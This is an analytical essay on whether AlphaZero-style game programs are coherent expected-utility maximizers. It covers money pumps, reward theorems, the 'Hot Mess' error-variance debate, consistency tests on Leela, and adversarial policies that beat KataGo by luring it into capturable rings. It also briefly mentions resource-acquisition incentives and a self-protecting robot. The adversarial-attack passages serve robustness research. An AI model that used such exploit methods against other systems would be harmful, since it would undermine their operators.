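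The same thing can happen in chess, with points instead of money. Suppose a program is winning but has circular preferences about where its rook should stand. It prefers the second square to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. If its opponent moves a king back and forth, the program will keep moving the rook around the three squares. Once the same position has occurred three times, the opponent can claim a draw, and the program gets half a point instead of the full point for a win.

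AlphaZero cannot have circular preferences between gambles on results, because it compares them by a single number, the expected result. It can still choose moves that don't best serve its preferences. The network's estimates may be wrong or inconsistent between positions, as tests of Leela Chess Zero and the Go program KataGo have confirmed. The program may also play a move other than the one it rates highest, as in the two-move search example.

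### How the scores set the attitude to risk

Once an agent ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, its utility function only has to specify how good a draw is compared with the other two results. AlphaZero scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, which puts a draw exactly halfway. An even chance of winning or losing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so AlphaZero is indifferent between that gamble and a sure draw. If the chance of winning is 51% and the chance of losing is 49%, the gamble is worth 0.02 and AlphaZero prefers it to the draw. With the chances reversed, the gamble is worth −0.02 and AlphaZero prefers the draw.

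With a different score for draws, the agent is no longer indifferent between taking a draw and gambling on a win. If a draw is worth d, the agent should gamble whenever its chance of winning is above (1 + d)/2.

| Score for a draw | Break-even chance of winning | Sure draw or even gamble? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Indifferent |
| −1/3 | 33% | Gamble |
| 0.5 | 75% | Draw |

The second row corresponds to football leagues, which give three points for a win and one for a draw. An agent with any of these scores satisfies all four axioms. A coherent agent can be bold or cautious in chess, as long as it applies the same exchange rate everywhere.

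The scores also make AlphaZero indifferent to the margin of victory, since z is +1 whether a Go player wins by half a point or by fifty. Suppose one move gives a 99% chance of winning by half a point, and another gives a 95% chance of winning by twenty points. The first is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the second 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so AlphaZero prefers the first move.

AlphaGo had the same kind of objective. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by half a point in the first game of their match, the smallest possible margin. We would expect such a score from a program that gives up points to make a win safer, but a hard-fought game could end the same way, so the score alone does not prove that AlphaGo was indifferent to its margin.

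An agent that values only winning also has no reason to win quickly if a slower win is just as certain, or to lose by less once every move loses. If its designers want it to win quickly or by a large margin, they have to include speed or margin in the objective.

The objective also limits how much the agent can gain. At a 99.9% chance of winning, the expected result is 0.998, and extra computing power could not raise it by more than 0.002. This weakens the incentive to acquire resources but does not remove it, because an agent that strictly maximizes would still take a gain of 0.002 if doing so had no downside.

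### Whether coherence predicts behaviour

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that we can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from coherence alone. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, reconstructs his argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) before replying to it. Her example is a creature that just twitches on the ground. We can define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to anything else, where a situation is the entire history of the world so far. The creature maximizes this function perfectly, as anything would if the function were built from its own behaviour.

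The construction works because the axioms do not restrict what counts as an outcome. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller has spent money to end up back at the start, but no one has exploited a traveller who wanted a trip to Paris. Similarly, someone who pays to trade from apple to quince to pear and back to apple might want exactly that sequence of trades. If outcomes can be whole histories, no observed behaviour is incoherent. Shah concludes that an argument for AI risk must also assume that the AI cares about the kind of outcome that power would help it achieve.

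AlphaZero is a good test of this objection because we know the outcomes it values are game results, and we can set up any position and see which move it chooses. We could give it three positions with two moves each. In the first, the moves lead to a win or a draw; in the second, a draw or a loss; and in the third, a win or a loss. There are eight possible sets of choices. Two are circular, such as choosing the win over the draw, the draw over the loss, and the loss over the win. The other six each match one ranking of the three results.

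Coherence about results therefore rules out two of the eight patterns. It allows an agent that always tries to lose, and one that likes draws best. Only one pattern fits the ranking of win, draw, loss, and we expect it from AlphaZero because of the scores its designers wrote. (An agent that was indifferent between all three results could produce any of the patterns, but it would be very unlikely to choose the win in a hundred such positions out of a hundred.)

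Shah grants that expected utility maximization is a meaningful description of an agent once we know what the agent would do in situations that never arise. We can find this out for AlphaZero, because it will search from positions it would never reach in its own games. We also have to decide in advance that the outcomes it values are game results. Otherwise, a utility function over whole histories could still fit whatever moves it chose.

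Shah also says that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually behave in a goal-directed way, because such a function has to be fairly simple. AlphaZero's utility function takes only three values. His objection is therefore much stronger against predictions about a future AI that we know only to be intelligent than against describing AlphaZero as goal-directed.

### Attributing goals by how well they predict

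The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to argue that we can attribute goals to a system when doing so lets us predict what it does. Someone playing against a strong program could in principle work out its next move from the code, but she does much better by asking what she would do in its place if she wanted to win. This approach doesn't help with the twitching creature, because saying that it wants to make exactly these twitches doesn't let us predict any new ones.

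We can measure how much it helps to assume that AlphaZero wants to win when predicting its moves. Suppose it has 32 legal moves. Someone who guesses at random gives the move it plays a probability of 1/32, and so needs 5 bits of information to learn which move it was. Suppose that someone who assumes it wants to win, and who can judge positions well, gives that move a probability of 1/2. She needs only 1 bit, which is 4 fewer for this move and 240 fewer over 60 moves like it. Someone who assumed that AlphaZero wants to lose would predict its moves worse than someone guessing at random.

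A measure like this depends on the observer as well as the program. A beginner knows that AlphaZero plays to win and can confidently predict the result, but she can't tell which moves lead to a win, so knowing the goal saves her few bits in predicting them. An observer can also make the opposite mistake. Shah points out that many people find it easiest to think of a laptop as pursuing a goal because they don't know how it works, yet nobody concludes that laptops will take over the world.

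Attributing a goal to AlphaZero, unlike attributing one to the laptop, still helps people who understand its search in detail to predict its play. The search also ranks moves partly by their expected results. This evidence supports attributing a goal about chess results, but not one about playing more chess or staying switched on, since neither would improve our predictions of its moves.

### Pressure towards coherence

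Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent. She replies that the likelihood of different kinds of behaviour is what matters, and that coherence arguments can change this without ruling anything out. An observer who is free to invent a utility function for an agent may find its behaviour coherent even when it conflicts with the agent's actual preferences.

Grace gives the example of an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 and can't attend the morning classes. Unless it wanted exactly this series of transactions, it has a reason to change if it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership but weighs the two differently each time. Grace thinks an agent that makes itself more consistent will usually end up with a less conflicted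 version of what it wanted before, and is unlikely to develop a taste for some particular sequence of purchases. Because it also wastes less effort, it will tend to pursue its goals more forcefully.

Grace describes three routes by which this pressure could act:

- The agent notices that its preferences conflict and reforms them.
- The process that produces the agent, whether design or selection, makes it more coherent.
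- Coherent agents beat incoherent ones in competition.

An AI Impacts page written mainly by Grace lists four conditions for the first route. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, stand to lose enough for it to matter, care about avoiding the loss, and be able to change its own preferences. AlphaZero fails at least the first and last. No input to its network describes its own preferences, and its only actions are chess moves, so it has no way to detect and correct conflicts between its evaluations.

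The second route applies. AlphaZero's designers gave it one numerical objective, which left no competing preferences about results to reconcile. Training then makes its evaluations more consistent. Suppose the network values a position at 0.4 for White, but values the position reached after both sides play the moves it predicts at only 0.1. These estimates conflict because the predicted moves should not change White's prospects. If both positions come from the same game, they share that game's result as their training target, so training on many similar games pulls the two estimates together.

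In AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the current best only if it won at least 55% of the games in a trial match. AlphaZero dropped this step and kept updating a single network. Finished engines still compete, since people who want the strongest one will stop using a program that throws away winning positions. Competition favours anything that wins more games, so it favours coherence only where incoherence worsens results, and it does not act on preferences about anything outside the game.

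Grace is cautious about how strong the pressure toward coherence is. She notes that humans still violate the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the arguments may not apply to something without preferences. For AlphaZero, the pressure from training also stops when training ends.

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have both doubted that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. Completeness is an obvious assumption to doubt. A chess coach, for example, might care about both results and how much her pupils learn. She may have no preference between a dull win and an instructive draw, or between the dull win and a slightly less instructive draw, even though she prefers the more instructive draw of the two.

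No utility function fits these preferences if we treat her lack of a preference as a tie, because the dull win would have to be exactly as good as both draws, which are not equally good. Someone could try to exploit her by getting her to swap the better draw for the win, and then the win for the worse draw. She can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already given up. If she follows this rule, she loses nothing by having incomplete preferences.

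AlphaZero does not have the problem of incomplete preferences, because its designers gave every result a number. The problem does matter for the claim that any sufficiently capable AI will become an expected utility maximizer. AlphaZero is poor evidence for that claim, since people built the maximization in from the start.

### When preferences reduce to reward

Reinforcement learning makes a stronger assumption than the four axioms, which is that we can express a goal as a sum of rewards, each depending only on what has just happened. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed this way. Bowling and colleagues tried to determine exactly when the hypothesis is true.

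The four axioms give a utility for each whole history. We can always turn this into rewards by defining the reward for a step as the change in utility when we add that step to the history. But this reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, and an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if we can write their utility as

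u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here t is one step, h is everything that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Under the fifth axiom, putting the same step before any two futures multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t).

In Atari games, MuZero uses a discount of 0.997 per step, so if one future is worth 100 points more than another, the difference shrinks to 99.7 points when both are a step further away. In chess, the only reward is the game's final result, z, and the discount is 1 for every move before the last. The total reward therefore equals the result, and an extra opening move does not change how much better a win is than a draw.

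We can represent the end of the game by setting the discount to 0. The fifth axiom then requires the agent to be indifferent between all futures that follow the final move, including another game and permanent shutdown. Bowling and colleagues allow discounts to differ between steps partly so that their theorem covers episodic tasks. So an objective can satisfy all five axioms and place no value on anything after the current game.

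A sensible goal can break the fifth axiom. Suppose a chess player wants to win a two-game match. If she won the first game, a draw in the second is as good as a win, because either gives her the match, but if she lost the first, a draw is as bad as a loss. No single reward for a draw in the second game can express this. The designers can fix the problem by including the match score in what the agent observes, so that the reward for a draw can depend on it. AlphaZero's input doesn't include the match score, and AlphaZero values a draw at 0 whatever happened in the previous game.

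Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already shown that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward for single steps. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent only has to act differently in the two states. Which action is acceptable in one state depends on what the agent does in the other, so no such reward captures the task. They also give efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

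Bowling and colleagues prove a version of the theorem in which the preferences belong to a designer rather than the agent. The designer may observe more than the agent does and sends it rewards. This describes AlphaZero well, since its designers are the ones who prefer wins. The theorem shows that their goal can be expressed as reward, but not how well the network pursues it. AlphaZero's objective was just as coherent before training, when the network's weights were random.

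### Incoherence as inconsistent error

A 2026 paper on language models uses the word in a different sense. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The paper came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. It divides a model's error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance

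Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ across repeated attempts at the same task. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Error-incoherence has little to do with the axioms. Suppose a chess program with circular preferences always moves its rook round the same three squares. Its preferences are incoherent, but its error-incoherence is 0 because it makes the same mistake on every attempt. A program with a coherent objective but a noisy search that finds different wrong moves each time would have high error-incoherence. Error-incoherence also differs from Carlsmith's execution coherence, which concerns whether an agent carries out its own plans.

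Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In most experiments, each model attempted each question at least 30 times. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error.

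Harder questions take longer, which could explain this result, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was considerably higher in the longer one. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and in most cases slightly reduced error-incoherence.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small language models to imitate a program that descends step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

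Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post's example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add, however, that if people train an AI on an unintended objective, greater capability will not remove the resulting bias, which could come to dominate the AI's errors.

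*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by a forum user called RobertM, questions both the measure and the conclusion. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, but it makes almost no errors and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A rock would count as coherent because it always does the same thing. RobertM also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the small models in the imitation experiment failed from lack of ability rather than from having the wrong goal.

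A simple calculation supports the first criticism. Suppose a program fails a single test with probability q, and we score each attempt as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average squared error is q, the squared bias is q², and the variance is q(1 − q), so error-incoherence is 1 − q. If the program improves from failing half the time to failing one time in ten, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Across many tests, error-incoherence can instead fall as the program improves, if the remaining failures are mostly on tests it never passes. But a rise in error-incoherence may just mean that a model has become better at its task.

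*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding on reasoning length. Perhaps long chains of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than short ones. Longer attempts would then disagree more because of the questions, whatever model was answering, and comparing attempts at the same question would not remove the effect. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

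In a reply to RobertM, a member of the research team agreed that "coherence" had confused readers and that parts of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's last author, apologised for sloppy passages in the blog post and revised it to clarify that the measure is separate from how many errors a model makes. These exchanges do not undermine the finding that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors, at least for the models and tasks in the study. That finding does not show that more capable systems have less coherent preferences, because none of the experiments tested preferences against the axioms.

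One of the paper's remedies resembles the averaging in AlphaZero's search. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for an AI acting in the real world, which can't undo an action and try again. AlphaZero can try again while choosing a move because its simulated moves don't change the real board.

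## How consistent superhuman play is when tested

AlphaZero's search averages away some of its network's errors, and tests on similar programs show how many are left. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so researchers have mostly tested open programs that learn in much the same way, mainly Leela Chess Zero (Leela) and the Go program KataGo. These tests measure consistency of play, which is how far a program's evaluations and moves agree with one another and with its objective.

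### Positions that should get the same evaluation

Nobody can check directly whether a superhuman program has judged a complicated chess position correctly. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, got round this problem by comparing Leela's evaluations of two positions that must have the same value. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, even if we can't tell which. They used four checks:

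- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result.
- **Board symmetries:** without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game.
- **Mirrored positions:** if White and Black swap positions, and the turn to move swaps too, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Recommended moves:** if Leela plays the move it rates highest, its evaluation should stay about the same.

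Leela ran 400 simulations per position, which is enough for superhuman play. For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the symmetry check the researchers generated 200,000 pawnless positions at random, with the same four pieces on each side.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.1 means the chance of winning has changed by 5 percentage points. The table gives the share of positions where the difference was larger than each threshold.

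| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 | Over 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Leela is consistent most of the time, but its rare failures can be very large. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

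Leela did much worse on symmetries than on mirrored positions, but the two tests were not equally hard. The symmetry test used random positions without pawns, which are unlike most of Leela's training positions. Fluri and colleagues applied seven transformations to each position and recorded the largest difference, so Leela had several chances to fail on each one. The mirrored test may be unusually easy. AlphaZero's network receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, and if Leela's does too, a mirrored position gives it almost the same input as the original.

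Some of the small differences in the other two checks probably come from how the search averages. Leela's value for a move is an average over the opponent's replies, including weak ones the search tried only a few times. After Leela plays the move, its evaluation of the new position is the value of the best reply alone.

Leela became more consistent with more search. With one simulation, which amounts to using the network alone, 32.9% of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.1. This fell to 2.6% with 400 simulations and 0.5% with 3,200. Fluri and colleagues consider the improvement slow because eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

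They also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined positions to increase the differences. With Leela at 1,600 simulations, 0.09% of the positions in the algorithm's first run had differences above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random positions. Failure rates on random positions are therefore a poor guide to how a program will do against someone looking for its weaknesses.

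Stockfish, which uses a different kind of search, also failed all four checks. Fluri and colleagues adjusted its search to make Stockfish about as strong as Leela. Its evaluations of mirrored positions then differed by more than 0.1 in 15.3% of cases. This isn't directly comparable with Leela's 0.07%, because Stockfish scores a position as a certain win well before it has found a forced checkmate, which exaggerates the differences.

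An older version of Stockfish's evaluation, which human experts designed, needed about 50 times as much search to match Leela. At the 0.1 threshold, it was more consistent than the newer version in three of the four checks. This advantage disappeared with equal search, so the extra search probably explains most of it.

### Endgames with known answers

Checks like these would miss a program that is consistently wrong. Chess endgames allow a stricter test because computers have solved every position with up to seven pieces, and databases called tablebases record the result of each one under perfect play.

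Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on three- and four-piece endgames, using every position where the choice of move could affect the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Choosing a slower win was not a mistake, which suits a program like AlphaZero because its objective does not reward faster wins.

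They compared a strong network with a weak one from early in its training. With 400 simulations, the strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames. The six four-piece endgames had about 20.6 million test positions between them, and adding up the mistakes gives these error rates:

| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

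The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, about one in every 29,000 positions. Both training and search brought Leela much closer to perfect play. In the queen-against-rook endgame, which Haque and colleagues examined most closely, Leela with search made mistakes only when the end of the game was many moves away. The network alone made more mistakes at distances from the end that few positions had, which suggests it had less chance to learn them.

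A little search can also lead to a worse move. In one position, pushing a pawn wins and a king move only draws. The network alone gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% to the king move's 34.8%. But it overvalued the position after the king move, so the search chose that move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations. Leela settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations.

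In more complicated positions, Leela can miss a win even after a very large search. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network gave the winning rook move a probability of 16.5% and a different rook move 35.9%, and Leela still had not found the checkmate after more than a million simulations. Zhou and Riis say a traditional engine would find it almost instantly. *Chess AI* (2021) reports a puzzle in which Leela missed a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions, having devoted 92.5% of its search to a single capture.

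### Games where one counter reverses the result

Leela rarely makes mistakes in simple endgames, but AlphaZero-style programs have far more trouble with some games that have much simpler rules. One is Nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

We can work out who should win with a short calculation. We write each heap as a sum of different numbers from the list 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then count how often each number appears across all the heaps. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 1 + 2, 1 + 4 and 2 + 4. Each number appears twice, so the player to move loses. If the last heap has 7 counters instead of 6, the player to move can win by taking one counter from it.

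A single counter can therefore reverse the result, so a player who sees only most of the heaps cannot tell who is winning, as they usually could from most of a chess or Go board. Zhou and Riis argue that this makes Nim very hard for a neural network to learn from self-play. The first games are full of mistakes, so their results are unreliable training data, and even a modest share of wrong results can stop a network from learning whether a count is odd or even.

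One AlphaZero-style program could play Nim well only with fewer than ten heaps. On larger boards, its network's evaluations of positions were often no better than guesses. Changing the training settings made little difference.

Zhou and Riis constructed a chess pawn endgame that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. In this case the network's value estimates were right, and the search corrected the mistake after a few simulations.

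Zhou and Riis use these results to distinguish two kinds of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, often by steering the game towards positions it knows. An "expert" finds the best move in any position that legal play can reach.

One example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap, because the players must then take single counters in turn and the first player takes the last one. A program can become a champion by memorizing this opening move. To be an expert, it has to determine whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even whenever the larger heap is still there.

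More recently, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) found the same gap between strong and perfect play in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. They trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and checked the programs' moves against exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever takes the top left square loses.

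In Chomp on a 10-by-11 board, the standard program chose a winning move only 47.4% of the time when one was available. In Connect Four, it agreed with the solver on 78.5% of moves in its own games, but on 58.9% in positions that Kong and colleagues reached by playing random moves. It made at least one mistake in each of its 60 test games in Connect Four and on this Chomp board.

The Connect Four figures may understate how well the program pursued its objective. The solver scores a quick win above a slow one, so a move that wins slowly can count as a mistake even though it doesn't change the result. This can't explain all the mistakes, because in Kong and colleagues' example game the program repeatedly made moves that gave up a winning position. The Chomp results don't have this problem, because that solver distinguishes only winning positions from losing ones.

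Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the program's training targets. In Chomp on the 10-by-11 board, the new program played all 60 test games without a mistake, but it found a winning move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

A program that is a champion but not an expert is vulnerable to an opponent that can steer the game towards unfamiliar positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an opponent, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and it played by the normal rules.

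An early version of the adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. It led KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

In Go, players place stones on a grid, and connected stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying the last empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring, which decides the game. Human players can easily learn to see the danger and save the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

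The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it is not a strong Go player. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot. Other people have since used the method against several leading Go programs.

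KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's usual type of network might judge whether groups are safe by a local method that fails for large groups.

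| Go program | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo from 2022, without these defences | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo from December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo from May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table use some version of the ring attack. Training KataGo on the original attack stopped it, but adversaries could still win with rings of a different size or shape. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no benefit. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations but worked less well against deeper search.

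The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, for example, another new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it ran 4,096. The vision transformer result suggests that the weakness is not specific to one type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may learn to misjudge groups in a way that neither side exploits.

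### Errors in MuZero's learned model

MuZero has another possible source of error, because its search relies on a learned world model instead of the rules. We can ask whether the model predicts real events correctly, and also whether its predictions agree with one another. In an Atari game, a consistent model should satisfy

v(h) = r + γ v(h′)

when MuZero takes the action it would normally choose. Here h is the current hidden state, v is its predicted value, r is the predicted reward for the action, h′ is the next hidden state, and γ is the discount. Suppose MuZero predicts 50 future points from the current state. It also predicts that its next action will score 2 points and lead to a state worth 45. With a discount of 0.997, the second calculation gives 2 + 0.997 × 45, or about 46.9, so at least one of the three predictions is wrong.

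MuZero's training compares each of these predictions with its own target, but doesn't compare the predictions with one another. Accurate predictions would agree, so training should bring them closer together, at least for the kinds of actions in the recordings. The model gets little correction for actions that MuZero rarely takes. The search limits the harm by mostly exploring moves that the policy gives a high probability, but this also makes it less likely to discover that a neglected move is good. Errors in the model may also explain why searching longer helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go.

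A model's predictions can agree with each other without being accurate. A model that predicted no rewards and a value of 0 for every state would satisfy the equation perfectly but be useless. A designer who trains the predictions to agree still needs to compare them with real games.

### Wrong estimates and unstable goals

AlphaZero-style programs choose moves by estimating how well each one serves their objective. A wrong estimate can make a program play a losing move even though its objective hasn't changed. If its objective were unstable, it would sometimes choose a draw or a loss even when it had correctly calculated that another move would win.

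The evidence suggests that these mistakes come from wrong estimates. In the queen-against-rook endgame, Leela stopped making mistakes when the end of the game was close enough for the search to reach, and the search could use the actual result instead of an estimate. More search also generally made Leela's play more accurate and KataGo harder to beat. We would expect this if both programs were trying to win and sometimes misjudged how. If they sometimes pursued a different goal, more search would make them reach the wrong result more reliably.

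Wang and colleagues also compared how KataGo's network responded to a ring of stones and to an almost identical position in which one changed stone broke the ring. A few parts of one layer responded very differently to the two positions, and training KataGo against the attack changed the responses there in a similar way. This suggests that the network has a specific problem with judging rings, though it doesn't fully explain the mistake.

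Overvaluing rings is harder to distinguish from having rings as an objective in the middle of a game, when the search can't reach the end and has to rely on the network's value estimate. If the network overvalues rings, KataGo will play towards them as if building them were its objective. We can still tell the difference by giving it more information about the result. A program with that objective would keep building rings after it had learned that they lose, whereas KataGo stopped losing to the original attack once its training included such positions.

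Losing to an adversary also differs from being money-pumped. A money pump works on an agent with circular preferences even if the agent knows exactly what each trade involves. KataGo's adversary depends on KataGo overestimating the safety of its ring. KataGo always ranks a win above a loss, and it would avoid the trap if its estimates were right.

### Whether an exploitable program can be coherent

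Someone could object that this defence makes coherence too easy. The money pump argument was supposed to show that a capable agent will not let others exploit it reliably, and an adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo does exploit it reliably. KataGo's weights are fixed during play, so the same attack will work again in the next game. Anyone who could bet on these games would make money from KataGo as reliably as from an agent with circular preferences.

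A standard measure from game theory supports the objection. Wang and colleagues define exploitability as how much better the best possible opponent would do than the game's value under perfect play. That value is 0 if the players take each colour equally often. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent who wins 97.3% of games and loses the rest averages 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 simulations is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. A program that chose its moves at random could be only slightly more exploitable. The measure depends only on the best possible opponent, so it doesn't reflect that KataGo would beat any human who plays normally.

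Leela's inconsistent evaluations allow something even closer to a money pump. Suppose Leela values a position at 0.4 and a rotated copy of it at 0.1, and we could bet with it at these prices. We sell Leela a ticket for 0.4 that pays the first position's result under perfect play, then buy a matching ticket on the rotated position from Leela for 0.1. The two positions must have the same result, so the payouts cancel and Leela is certain to lose 0.3, even though it consistently ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss.

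The four axioms don't rule out this loss, because they take the probabilities in each gamble as given. Stricter theories of rational choice also require an agent's probabilities to be consistent with each other, and Leela's are not. The objection that superhuman play does not guarantee coherence is therefore correct by that stricter standard.

But the stricter standard is too demanding for any real chess program. Suppose a program were fully consistent, so that its evaluation of every position exactly matched its evaluation of the best position it could move to, and suppose it always scored finished games correctly. Its evaluations would then be right one move before the end, then two moves before the end, and so on back to the opening position, which means it would have solved chess.

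## Which kinds of self-model these agents have and lack

Omohundro's chess robot can protect itself only because it has a self-model. An agent can represent some facts about itself and not others, so it would be too simple to say that AlphaZero has no self-model. The table lists six things an agent might represent, roughly from least to most demanding, and the evidence that would show an agent represents each one.

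| What the agent represents | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Which pieces belong to the player to move | The way the program encodes its input |
| Moves it might make later | The search procedure, or moves that researchers can read from inside the network |
| A figure it controls in the game | Facts about the figure inside the network that affect its choices |
| What its strategy reveals to an opponent | Calculations about what it would do with cards it doesn't hold |
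| Its own limits and errors | An estimate of its own error that affects its choices |
| Itself as a program on a computer | A world model that includes the computer and affects its choices |

### Whose pieces are whose

AlphaZero's input separates the pieces of the player to move from the opponent's. Six grids show the king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns of the side to move, and another six show the other side's (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*). When Black is to move, the program turns the board around.

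*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela's network receives the board in the same way. This probably explains why the network's evaluations of mirrored positions were so consistent.

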